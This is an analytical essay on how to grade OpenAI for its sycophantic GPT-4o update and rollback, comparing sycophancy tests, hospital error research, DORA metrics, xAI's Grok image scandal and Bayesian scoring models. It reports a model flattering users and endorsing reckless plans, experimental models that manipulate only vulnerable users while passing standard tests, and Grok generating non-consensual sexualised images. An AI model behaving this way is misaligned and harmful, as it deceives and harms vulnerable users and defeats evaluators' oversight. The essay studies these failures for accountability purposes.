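The good metrics are a weaker defence than they appear because they weren't independent of the training. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, then used the same kind of clicks in the A/B test to judge the result. If users reward flattery, training on their clicks produces a flattering model, which then scores well in the A/B test. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, as happens with both the thumbs signal and the A/B test.

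Lambert also wonders whether HH might have been a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. The metrics would then have been accurate on average. But if the harm falls on a few people in a bad state, an average is the wrong basis for the release decision, because their experience barely changes the average. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail.

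### Whether an existing test would have caught HH

Adler was less sure than many critics that OpenAI would have stopped HH if it had run one of the public tests. He thinks the company should have had such tests, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he asked what they would have shown. HH was in general use for only about four days, and there seems to be no published benchmark score for it, so the answer has to be inferred from other models and from how the tests work.

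*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that 73.5% of 102 other models were less sycophantic than the average for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT with GPT-4o more sycophantic and less willing to push back than ChatGPT with GPT-5. These results suggest that GPT-4o was fairly agreeable, but neither study tested the withdrawn version, so they don't show how sycophantic that version was. Scores can also change while the product name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5's behaviour in one set of tests had completely reversed between August and October 2025.

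The public tests might have missed HH because of how they score models. In the feedback experiment by Sharma and colleagues, a model counts as sycophantic if its comments change with what the user says about the work. A model that calls every poem brilliant, whoever wrote it, could therefore get a good score. This is a weakness because HH seems to have praised people without much of a hint. The "Are you sure?" experiment measures whether a model abandons a correct answer, so it could miss a model that sticks to the facts but encourages someone's reckless plan.

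Later research supports this doubt. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on everyday choices such as a cat's name. GPT-4o agreed 8 percentage points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with a neutral question, which makes it look slightly resistant to flattery. But when a user said they had already chosen Luna, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A developer who tested only the first wording could have been reassured.

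Different tests also seem to pick up different faults. *Syco-bench*, a set of four sycophancy tests, found only weak links between a model's scores on them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced two kinds of sycophancy to different stages of training. Models already deferred to claims in a prompt before they were trained as assistants, but for the most part they began abandoning their answers in response to objections only after that training. OpenAI would have needed several tests, including one for unprompted praise and one for approval of users' bad personal decisions.

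Williams and colleagues found the most worrying evidence when they ran the tests from Sharma and colleagues on their own manipulative models. The scores often didn't change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they were no different from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the models' scores, but the models remained just as harmful in therapy-style conversations.

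But HH was a much easier case, because it flattered people so openly that they complained on the day the rollout finished, while the models in those experiments hid their worst behaviour from most users. Williams and colleagues also found that another language model could reliably spot harmful answers when the harm was obvious, as in the therapy and politics conversations. OpenAI could have written a few hundred prompts in which people described bad plans, weak business ideas or a decision to stop their medication, and had a person or a model grade the replies from HH and the previous version. Researchers were already using this method in 2023, and it would probably have shown the problem.

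So the more secure case for a lower grade is that OpenAI had a written rule, years of published warnings and the means to build a sycophancy test, but released HH without one. The case shouldn't rest on the claim that a ready-made benchmark would have stopped the release. Even a test might not have stopped it, because OpenAI's existing evaluations for hallucination and deception didn't normally block a launch. A sycophancy score with the same status would have given the testers a number to support their objection, but the company could still have overruled them.

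## The case for raising the grade because the developer corrected itself

Any developer that updates its models often will release a faulty one sooner or later, and OpenAI would have done so even if its review had been good enough to stop HH. On this view, a grader learns little from the release of a bad update. Developers differ in whether they notice a fault, reverse it and tell the public. OpenAI did all three with GPT-4o, so its grade should go up, at least relative to companies that don't.

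### Why some faults only show up in use

OpenAI made a version of this argument in its own defence. Its 2 May postmortem included the lesson "Our evals won't catch everything". OpenAI wrote that it tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it knows about, but relies partly on real-world use to find subtler problems, such as changes in tone. It added that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind what it learns from that use.

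This is plausible, because someone has to think of a question before it can go into a test. OpenAI said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. A test set based on how people used ChatGPT in early 2024 would have contained few such questions.

Trials before release are also too small to show rare harms. Suppose a fault does serious damage in one conversation out of 100,000. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week after release, there will be about 5,000 cases a week.

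Developers that update their models often are more likely to have an incident. If each update has a one-in-ten chance of carrying a serious fault past review, a developer that ships five has a 41% chance of at least one incident, so a single incident is weak evidence of carelessness. How long a fault lasts may matter more to users than how many faults there are. Four bad updates that each last four days expose users for 16 days, while one that lasts three months exposes them for about 90.

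HH fits this argument only partly, because its flattery was too common to count as a rare harm. Real-world use revealed what the automated tests had missed, but OpenAI could have found out more easily by following up on its staff's doubts.

Some commentators still gave the company credit. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting metrics overrule its testers, and he had called its first explanation "relatively thin," but he was "delighted" by the second. He compared it to a good outage postmortem and called the planned precautions sensible. He did not praise the rollback itself.

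### Edmondson's study of hospital errors

The best empirical support for this view comes from hospitals. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, joined a team of medical researchers measuring how often hospital staff made medication errors. Studies of airline crews had linked good teamwork to fewer errors, and she expected the same in hospitals, as she recalls in Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*. Instead, she found that better teamwork was linked to more measured errors, and she published the result in 1996.

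Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a digest of the 1996 paper, describes a study of eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days (a patient day is one patient in hospital for one day). Edmondson also sent a survey about teamwork and leadership to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 returned it.

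Units with better ratings had more recorded errors. A unit's error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with its staff's opinion of the nurse manager's coaching, 0.74 with working relationships, and 0.76 with the unit's perceived performance, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. The link became slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for severity of illness, which counts against the explanation that the better teams got sicker patients.

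She concluded that staff in well-led units were probably more willing to report mistakes. The most convincing evidence comes from splitting the errors by how investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports. It was 0.31, and not statistically significant, for errors that also appeared in the charts, where detection depended less on nurses reporting them.

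Edmondson also sent a research assistant, Andy Molinsky, to observe the units without telling him their error rates or survey results. Molinsky ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most open unit, the nurse manager thought a "nonpunitive environment" was essential. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

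Eight units is a very small sample, and some of the evidence is weaker than later retellings suggest. Edmondson's account in Behavioral Scientist relies partly on a survey question about whether a unit held mistakes against people. In the original paper, the correlation between that question and the error rate was 0.44, which wasn't significant, and the correlation for a broader score of willingness to report was little stronger.

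Edmondson also couldn't separate the errors that staff made from the errors that investigators detected. A ward that made 20 errors and revealed 18 would look three times worse than one that made 30 and revealed six, even though it made fewer errors. Her data fit that example, but they would also fit open wards making as many errors as the others, or more. She treated the idea that open wards make fewer errors as speculation.

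### Blameless postmortems

Software engineers apply similar reasoning in practice. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from Google's guide to running large online services, starts from the premise that outages are inevitable when a system is big and changes fast. Outages recur if nobody studies them, so Google expects a written postmortem after any significant incident.

The postmortem should be blameless, meaning its writer assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. The writer then looks for why that information was incomplete or wrong. Google argues that people who expect punishment will hide problems, which the company then can't fix. Google also warns against stigmatising people or teams for producing postmortems often.

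One of Google's examples is close to the GPT-4o case. An engineer released a thoroughly tested change, but it interacted unexpectedly with another part of the system and took down a critical service. He rolled it back immediately, so the outage lasted only four minutes. His colleagues gave him two small bonuses, and thousands of staff, including Google's founders, applauded him at a company meeting in 2014.

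Google says it is confident that this culture has led to fewer outages, but gives no figures. The chapter makes rollbacks sound admirable, but it also lists them among the events that should trigger a postmortem, along with a "monitoring failure", which usually means that a person found the problem before the automated systems did. The April update would probably meet both criteria.

### What carries over to AI developers

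A count of known incidents measures openness as well as safety. A developer that investigates its failures and publishes them gives the Future of Life Institute's reviewers more to hold against it than one that stays quiet, just as the wards where staff were open about errors looked worse than those where staff were afraid to report them. Graders who ignore this may reward silence and encourage companies to hide faults.

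But the GPT-4o update was a poor example of a fault that only an honest company would reveal, because millions of people were using the model and could see the flattery for themselves. OpenAI could still have kept secret that its testers had raised doubts, that it had no release test for sycophancy, and that it had considered holding the update back. Of everything OpenAI did, admitting these things most resembles a nurse reporting her own mistake.

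Edmondson's finding is also hard to apply to a whole company. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she said the effect was "not an 'organizational culture' effect" but belonged to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people. Some wards in a hospital could be open while others were fearful. At OpenAI, the Model Behavior team seems to have spoken freely about HH, but the people who decided on the launch went ahead anyway. A grader who credited the company with an open culture would be rewarding it for the conduct of a team it had overruled.

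Blamelessness doesn't transfer easily to safety grades either. It protects employees so that their employer can learn what happened. An outside grader is judging the employer, which chose the tests, set the schedule and decided how much its testers' opinions counted, so the grader can mark down the company even if the company doesn't blame its engineers.

Edmondson herself doesn't think that every failure deserves tolerance. Edmondson (2011), in *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, sorts failures into three kinds:

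- **Preventable:** someone departs from a known procedure in routine work, through inattention, lack of skill or deliberate choice.
- **Complexity-related:** a new combination of people, needs and problems produces a fault that nobody had met before.
- **Intelligent:** an experiment at the edge of current knowledge fails, but teaches something that its designers couldn't have learned otherwise.

OpenAI says that several changes, harmless on their own, tipped the model toward sycophancy when combined, which sounds like a complexity-related failure. The decision to launch is harder to excuse as one, because OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy and a warning from its testers. HH was not a good experiment either. Edmondson says a well-run experiment is no larger than it needs to be, but OpenAI went from a trial with a small number of users to a full rollout that took two days. It later said it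 would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try an update first and comment on it. It would have been better for HH to fail at that stage.

She also describes the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull when they see or suspect a problem. If they can't solve it within a minute, the line stops, despite the lost revenue. OpenAI's testers had no comparable way to stop a release. Toyota's practice is as much a part of learning from failure as the blameless report is, and it catches problems before the car reaches a customer.

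### xAI's slower correction of Grok

The case for giving OpenAI credit looks stronger when OpenAI is compared with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was slow to correct itself. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where users can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it. Grok then posts the result publicly. As early as May 2025, journalists reported that Grok would undress women in photographs on request.

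The requests multiplied in late December, and on 31 December Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, the New York Times journalists Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

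The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and put the total at just over three million images. It also estimated that more than 23,000 of these showed children, but it extrapolated this from 101 such images in a sample of 20,000.

The French government objected almost at once, calling the content "clearly illegal" on 2 January, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Some of the images came down, but Grok kept generating new ones. On 6 January X's head of product announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

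X first limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues (other reports say 9 January). The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still generate them, and everyone else could still use the "Edit image" feature on X or, according to TechSpot, the separate Grok app. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that critics found the change "insulting" and "not effective". Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days.

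On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers too, and that X would also block some image requests based on the user's location. Afterwards, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could also still make sexual images in private through Grok's app and website.

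Nine reporters tested the new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, and found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualized images, even when they told it that the person hadn't consented. The restrictions had made some difference, since the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that the public account no longer produced "the same flood". By 19 March xAI had also limited image generation in its separate app and website to paying subscribers. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found sexualised fakes of famous women still on Grok's platform.

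Regulators have not finished with the case. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January. In October it began deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

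OpenAI withdrew HH from everyone within days and called its launch a mistake. xAI could easily have stopped the harm at the start by switching off image editing, but it restricted one route at a time and left others open for months. A grading scale that gives no weight to correction would not reflect this difference.

However, xAI is a low standard. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, their absence was closer to a deliberate choice than to an unavoidable error. The comparison then supports ranking OpenAI above xAI, but it doesn't show that the rollback should raise OpenAI's grade.

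### Faults that users like or cannot see

The more serious objection to giving OpenAI credit is that its users did much of the work of identifying the problem. They posted the screenshots, and Altman's first public acknowledgement was a reply to one of them. OpenAI said it spent the weekend watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but hasn't said what those signals would have shown without the complaints. The measures it used before launch had favored HH, since people in the A/B test liked it.

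Reversing the update was also easy, because OpenAI had an older version ready to restore and the most vocal users wanted the new one gone. The company did give something up, since people had returned to ChatGPT more often with HH in testing. But keeping a model that was being publicly mocked would have hurt the company more.

How much credit the rollback deserves depends on how many badly run companies would have done the same. Suppose a grader initially thinks a company is equally likely to be well or badly run. If 95% of well-run companies and 80% of badly run ones would withdraw a model after an uproar like this one, a withdrawal raises the chance that the company is well run from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose that nobody outside the company has noticed the fault, and that 70% of well-run companies but only 10% of badly run ones would withdraw the model. A withdrawal then raises the chance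 to 88%. These percentages are invented, but a withdrawal before outsiders noticed the fault would be better evidence than one made under pressure.

Grok complicates this objection. xAI faced a louder outcry than OpenAI did and still only partly corrected the problem, so public pressure evidently doesn't force every company to act. But the pressure on xAI came mostly from victims and governments, while many of Grok's users wanted the images and came to X to get them. OpenAI was under pressure from its own customers, so the April rollback is little evidence of what it would do about a fault they enjoyed.

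Sycophancy could easily have been such a fault. HH's flattery was so crude that strangers could laugh at it. A model that validated people a little less obviously might have kept its good test results without producing screenshots worth sharing. The people it harmed might have been the least likely to complain, since someone told that their reckless plan is brave may be pleased with the answer.

Some faults would be invisible to almost everyone. If a real chatbot learned to manipulate only a few receptive users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did, most users would have nothing to report, and the manipulated users would give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

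OpenAI's withdrawal of the o4-mini version in June 2025 is better evidence of self-correction, because the company acted on its own monitoring, without a public outcry. But the content flags that revealed the problem with o4-mini might not catch a model that gently encouraged someone's bad decision.

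## The case for scoring the launch and the response separately

A grader can accept both the arguments for lowering OpenAI's grade, which concern what it did before it released HH, and the arguments for raising it, which concern the days afterwards. The launch is evidence of how well OpenAI tests its models and the withdrawal is evidence of how well it deals with faults after release, and a company can be good at one but bad at the other.

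Suppose two developers each release 100 updates. The first ships 5 serious faults and reverses 2, leaving 3 in place. The second ships 20 and reverses 16, leaving 4. A grader who looked only at the faults left in place would give them nearly the same mark. That single grade would not show that the first developer needs better monitoring and an easier way to restore old versions, while the second needs better tests before release.

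### How software teams measure failure and recovery

Software engineers have measured failed releases and recovery separately for years. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, surveys software professionals every year about how their teams release changes. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, describes five measures, two of which fit a rollback closely. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback or a quick repair. The failed deployment recovery time is how long the team takes to recover. HH would count as one failed change, with a recovery time of about four days from the end of the rollout.

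DORA had statistical reasons for reporting separate numbers. In its first study, in 2014, the fail rate did not correlate well enough with the other measures to form a single score with them (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*). DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) found that the fail rate correlated strongly with the other measures, but the original four still did not form one factor. The researchers now group recovery time with the speed of releases, and the fail rate with the share of releases that teams make only to fix bugs.

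The 2024 report also sorts teams into four groups according to their answers:

| Group | Changes that fail | Time to recover | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 5% | Less than an hour | 19% |
| High | 20% | Less than a day | 22% |
| Medium | 10% | Less than a day | 35% |
| Low | 40% | A week to a month | 25% |

DORA's "high" teams fail twice as often as its "medium" ones and, within the survey's broad bands, recover no faster. They rank higher because they release changes sooner and more often. DORA acknowledges that it chose this ranking and that there may be no universal answer to whether speed or reliability matters more. A safety grader would probably reverse the order, and can do so because DORA publishes the numbers behind the labels.

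The 2024 survey supports separate scores because more than half of the teams performed differently on speed, which includes recovery, than on stability. A single score would lose little information about the elite teams, which do well on everything, or the low ones, which do badly on everything.

A safety grader would have to change DORA's definition of a failure, though. A team reports a failed change when it has to step in and fix something, so a developer that never steps in could report a perfect record. GG, the version that OpenAI restored in April 2025, was part of the run of updates that Altman had called too sycophantic, yet it would probably count as a success by this measure. A grader needs a definition of a serious fault that doesn't depend on whether the developer acts.

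DORA is clearer about changes that a team stops before users can experience them. It doesn't count them as failures, and treats the stop as evidence that the process works. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had no failure to report if it had listened to its testers and withheld HH. A fault found during an A/B test is harder to classify, because even a small test exposes real users to it.

### A worked example

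A grader who scores the launch and the response separately must still decide whether to trust a developer more or less after a rollback. A small probability model can help, though its figures are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI developers.

Suppose every developer is either careful or careless, and the grader initially thinks the two are equally likely. Careful developers ship a serious fault in 5% of updates and careless ones in 20%. Once a fault has shipped, careful developers reverse it 80% of the time and careless ones 40% of the time. The chance that an update is rolled back is therefore 5% × 80% = 4% for a careful developer and 20% × 40% = 8% for a careless one.

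A rollback is therefore twice as likely to come from a careless developer. Since the grader started with even odds, the chance that the developer is careful becomes 4 ÷ (4 + 8), or 33%. The same calculation works for the other two things that can happen after an update:

| What happens | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Belief that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious fault | 95% | 80% | Rises from 50% to 54% |
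| Serious fault, reversed | 4% | 8% | Falls from 50% to 33% |
| Serious fault, not reversed | 1% | 12% | Falls from 50% to 8% |

Some of the disagreement over the GPT-4o rollback may come from people making different comparisons. The rollback reflects badly on the developer compared with releasing an update that had no fault, but very well compared with leaving a fault in place.

The grader can also do the calculation in two steps. The faulty launch lowers the estimated probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 20%, because careless developers ship faults four times as often as careful ones. Careful developers reverse faults twice as often as careless ones, so the reversal then raises the probability to 33%, which is still below the original 50%.

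### When a rollback should raise the grade

The two steps lead to a general condition. Write *f* for the rate at which developers ship serious faults and *r* for the rate at which they reverse them. Then:

odds after a rollback = odds before × (*f* careful ÷ *f* careless) × (*r* careful ÷ *r* careless)

The odds rise only if the two fractions multiply to more than one, which means:

*r* careful ÷ *r* careless > *f* careless ÷ *f* careful

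A rollback should raise the grade only if the factor by which careful developers are more likely to reverse a fault is larger than the factor by which careless developers are more likely to ship one. In the example, careful developers are twice as likely to reverse a fault, but careless developers are four times as likely to ship one, so the grade falls.

With other figures, a rollback counts in the developer's favor. Suppose careful developers ship serious faults in 10% of updates and careless ones in 12%, but careful developers roll back 80% of their faulty updates and careless ones only 30%. The chance that an update is rolled back is then 8% for a careful developer and 3.6% for a careless one. A grader who starts out 50% confident that a developer is careful should become about 69% confident after a rollback, but only about 51% after a faultless update. A clean launch reveals little here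 because both groups ship faults at almost the same rate, while a fault gives the grader a chance to see what the developer does next.

People who disagree about OpenAI can use the condition to find out why. Some may think almost any developer could have shipped HH, because the fault came from an unforeseen combination of changes. They believe careful and careless developers ship faulty models at similar rates, so they should give OpenAI credit if careless developers seldom withdraw bad models. Others may think a careful developer would have tested for sycophancy or listened to its testers, which means they believe careless developers ship faulty models much more often.

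The evidence about OpenAI's review favours the second view. The response also deserves less credit because of the public uproar. If the uproar raises the reversal rates to 95% for careful developers and 80% for careless ones, while the fault rates stay at 5% and 20%, the probability that the developer is careful is about 23% after the rollback, barely above the 20% after the launch alone. A grader who must use one grade should therefore probably lower it, though a little less than if OpenAI had kept HH.

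But the model assumes that a developer who tests well also responds well. If the two abilities are unrelated, the grader should estimate each separately. With the original figures, the probability that the developer tests well falls from 50% to 20%, and the probability that it responds well rises from 50% to 67%. The single figure of 33% describes neither ability. In real developers the two abilities are probably partly related, since DORA's measures are correlated but do not fit into one score.

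### Faults that nobody notices

So far, we have assumed that the grader knows about every serious fault. In practice, a developer can leave a fault in place and outsiders may never hear of it, so the update looks clean. If that happens with every unreversed fault in the original example, the chance of an apparently clean update is 96% for a careful developer and 92% for a careless one. Such an update raises the belief that the developer is careful to only 51%, instead of 54%. Evidence would still accumulate over a long record, but much more slowly.

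People can find many more problems when they look harder. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of medical studies, compared how often doctors found blood clots under different policies. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they investigated only if a patient's condition called for it. They found clots in 15.1% of a group that had a scheduled scan on the seventh day, and in 20.7% of a group scanned twice a week in intensive care.

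The two higher figures each come from one group of patients, so other differences between hospitals may explain part of the gap. But few people would conclude that the hospital with the most scans was the most dangerous. The same caution applies to Edmondson's open wards and to a developer that monitors its models closely.

The medical evidence also complicates the case for rewarding developers who find more faults. Routine scans found more clots without reducing the number that reached the lungs. Extra monitoring of a chatbot may likewise find some faults too minor to affect anyone. A grader should record how severe a fault was and how it was found.

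### Counting updates as well as faults

A launch score should use the share of updates that had a serious fault rather than the number of them, because developers that update their models often will have more incidents.

The difference matters for GPT-4o. Suppose HH was one of its five major updates and the other four were faultless. Under the original illustrative figures, each faultless update slightly favours the careful developer, and together the four raise the grader's belief that the developer is careful from 33% to about 50%. After nine faultless updates and one rollback, that belief would be 70%.

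With so few updates, though, the result depends heavily on how the grader classifies each one. If GG also counts as a serious fault that OpenAI left in place, the belief falls from 50% to about 7%. Reasonable people could disagree about GG, which drew far less criticism than HH, so a published failure rate should come with a list of the updates used to calculate it.

Developers could also improve their rate without becoming safer, for example by splitting one update into ten trivial ones, nine of which would be very unlikely to go wrong. Harvey warns that teams will try to game DORA's measures if managers turn them into targets. A grader could reduce the problem by counting only updates that noticeably change a model's behaviour, but someone would then have to decide which updates qualify.

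The larger obstacle is missing data. Developers don't always announce changes to a model, and outsiders can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many changes there were. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that transparency about the large models behind AI products declined in 2025, while documented incidents increased. It also found that nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy or explainability. Failure rates for model updates are likely to be at least as hard to compare.

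Even good data would not make every comparison fair. DORA's measures can apply to any kind of software, including language models, but Harvey advises using them on one product at a time and warns against comparing very different products or combining results across a whole organisation. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) adds that the most useful comparison is between a service and its own past. So a grader can be more confident that ChatGPT's updates have become more reliable since 2025 than that they are more reliable than another company's. A scorecard is meant to compare companies, and it would do this best with similar products, such as chatbots that developers run on their own servers.

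### Models that a developer cannot recall

OpenAI could withdraw HH because the model ran on servers the company controlled. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, also publish model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model and share copies, even if the developer later withdraws it.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, an open-weight language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. A grader who timed Microsoft's decision would record a recovery within hours, even though the model never stopped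 being available.

Microsoft's release of WizardLM 2 also shows why the launch needs its own score. Missing the toxicity test was a failure of pre-release review, whether or not the model was toxic. The review mattered more than it would have for a hosted model because nobody could undo the release.

Giving every open-weight developer a zero for response would be unfair, because a developer can still remove the official copy, warn users, ask other sites to take copies down and publish a corrected version. It may also run its own chatbot on the same model, and it can roll that back normally. The grader can score these steps and separately record how much of the exposure they ended.

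Open weights also have an advantage when an update goes wrong, because people who use an older version can keep it. OpenAI, by contrast, moved hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users to HH within two days, and most of them had not asked for a new version. An open-weight release may spread more slowly, but its faults can last much longer. A comparison of the two kinds of developer should therefore consider how many people a fault affected and for how long, as well as whether the developer withdrew the model.

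### Readers who want one grade

The main practical objection to separate scores is that they make a scorecard harder to use. Journalists, customers and legislators may look at one letter and ignore the rest. Research on hospital ratings supports this worry. *An International Comparison of Web-based Reporting About Health Care Quality* describes choosing a provider as complex when it does well on one aspect of care and badly on another. *The elicitation of patient and physician preferences for calculating consumer-based composite measures* calls summary scores a promising way to reduce the data patients face, provided the scores reflect what patients care about.

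That condition is important because no fixed weighting suits every reader of an AI scorecard. A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients may care most about whether bad updates get through, while a regulator who expects some failures may care more about how companies respond.

A single grade can also hide the weakness that a reader most needs to know about. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars. The rating combines five groups of measures, and some hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety still received five stars. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) introduced a four-star cap for such hospitals if they had enough safety data. The cap affected 15 hospitals in 2026. From 2027, CMS will instead deduct a star from hospitals with poor safety scores, unless they have only one star.

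The cap prevents a misleading five-star rating, but CMS had no plans to mark which hospitals it had capped. A patient who sees four stars can't tell whether a hospital is good all round or excellent apart from its safety record. The hospital itself has to compare its summary score with the published ranges to find out whether it was capped.

European car ratings offer a better model. Euro NCAP, which tests new cars, now scores four stages separately: safe driving, crash avoidance, protection during a crash and safety afterwards (Euro NCAP, 2025). Buyers still get one star rating, but Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) requires a car to reach a minimum score in every stage to earn a given number of stars. The normal minimum is 80% for five stars and falls by ten points for each star below that, although two of the stages have easier thresholds while the system is new.

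If an AI scorecard used Euro NCAP's thresholds and gave a developer 45% for a launch and 85% for its response, the average of 65% would be worth three stars. Under Euro NCAP's rule, the rating depends on the lower score, so the developer would get one star. Euro NCAP lets a carmaker use a few surplus points from one stage to make up a shortfall in the next, but points from the post-crash stage, such as those for rescue information, can't be used this way.

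This rule would be harsh on a developer that had one bad launch and then did everything right, and the size of the credit may affect how developers behave. A scorecard could choose a gentler rule, but it is more important that it publishes the rule and prints the two marks beside the grade, so that readers who disagree with the weighting can apply their own. The Future of Life Institute already prints six domain grades under each company's overall grade, which suggests that its readers can handle some detail. However, its incident indicator still combines the failure and the response.

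A developer with no known faults has no response to grade. It hasn't earned full marks for handling a fault, but a zero would penalize it for a clean record. Graders could leave the response mark blank, or base it on rollback drills and say clearly that the developer's rollback process hasn't been tested in a real incident.

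## How fast the fix came and how much it fixed

A grader who marks the response separately has to decide how long the fault lasted and how much of it the developer removed. OpenAI's response looks fast when measured from the release of HH, the update it rolled back. But GG, the version it restored, was sycophantic too, so the response looks much slower when measured from March 2025, when OpenAI's leaders first heard about disturbing conversations with ChatGPT.

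### When the clock starts

OpenAI changed the system prompt about three days after the rollout began and had restored the older version for everyone after about five. The company says the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The prompt change followed within a day, and the full reversal within about two.

Altman and other OpenAI leaders received the strange emails in March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a less validating default model, GPT-5, came only in August. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October to respond better to people in distress.

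| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recognises the fault in HH, 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, late 27 April | Less than a day |
| HH rollout begins, 24 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, late 27 April | About 3 days |
| HH rollout begins, 24 April | Rollback ends, 29 April | About 5 days |
| Emails reach OpenAI's leaders, March | GPT-5 comes out, 7 August | 4 to 5 months |
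| Emails reach OpenAI's leaders, March | GPT-5 update begins, 3 October | 6 to 7 months |

The short intervals measure how well OpenAI deals with a fault it has recognised, while the long ones also measure how well it recognises faults, which it was poorly placed to do. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI therefore didn't know how common disturbing conversations were.

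Measuring from the emails is still harsh, because any company with hundreds of millions of users gets odd messages, and a few of them aren't enough to establish that a model is faulty. A fairer starting point for the longer interval is 27 April, when Altman's post about the "last couple of" updates showed that he knew of a fault beyond HH. GPT-5 came out 102 days later.

### Which version OpenAI restored

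According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back only as far as GG, a version from late March, because it wanted to keep that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names the restored version as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from November 2024. This is almost certainly a mistake. OpenAI's release notes list three later updates to GPT-4o, on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April, and the entry for 29 April says the company had reverted "the most recent update". The longer postmortem also describes a return to "the previous GPT‑4o version".

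The mistake may come from how OpenAI names models in its API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. When the March version came out, the API offered it only under a rolling name, chatgpt-4o-latest, and OpenAI planned to add a dated version in the following weeks. The November model may still have been the newest one with a date in its name.

The difference matters because restoring the November version might have been a more thorough fix. That version came before the updates of early 2025, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, increased usage and made ChatGPT act like a friend and confidant. Even the January version may have been too validating, since GG didn't come out until 27 March and at least some of the March emails were probably about an older model. It isn't clear how far back OpenAI would have had to go.

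GG was a reasonable choice in an emergency because OpenAI had run it for four weeks without a comparable uproar, and an older version would have been worse at tasks many people relied on. Keeping it for months is harder to defend. If GG stayed the default until GPT-5 came out, people used it for another 100 days, while HH was in general use for about four days. Assuming similar numbers of users, HH did more harm than GG did in those 100 days only if it was more than 25 times as harmful per day.

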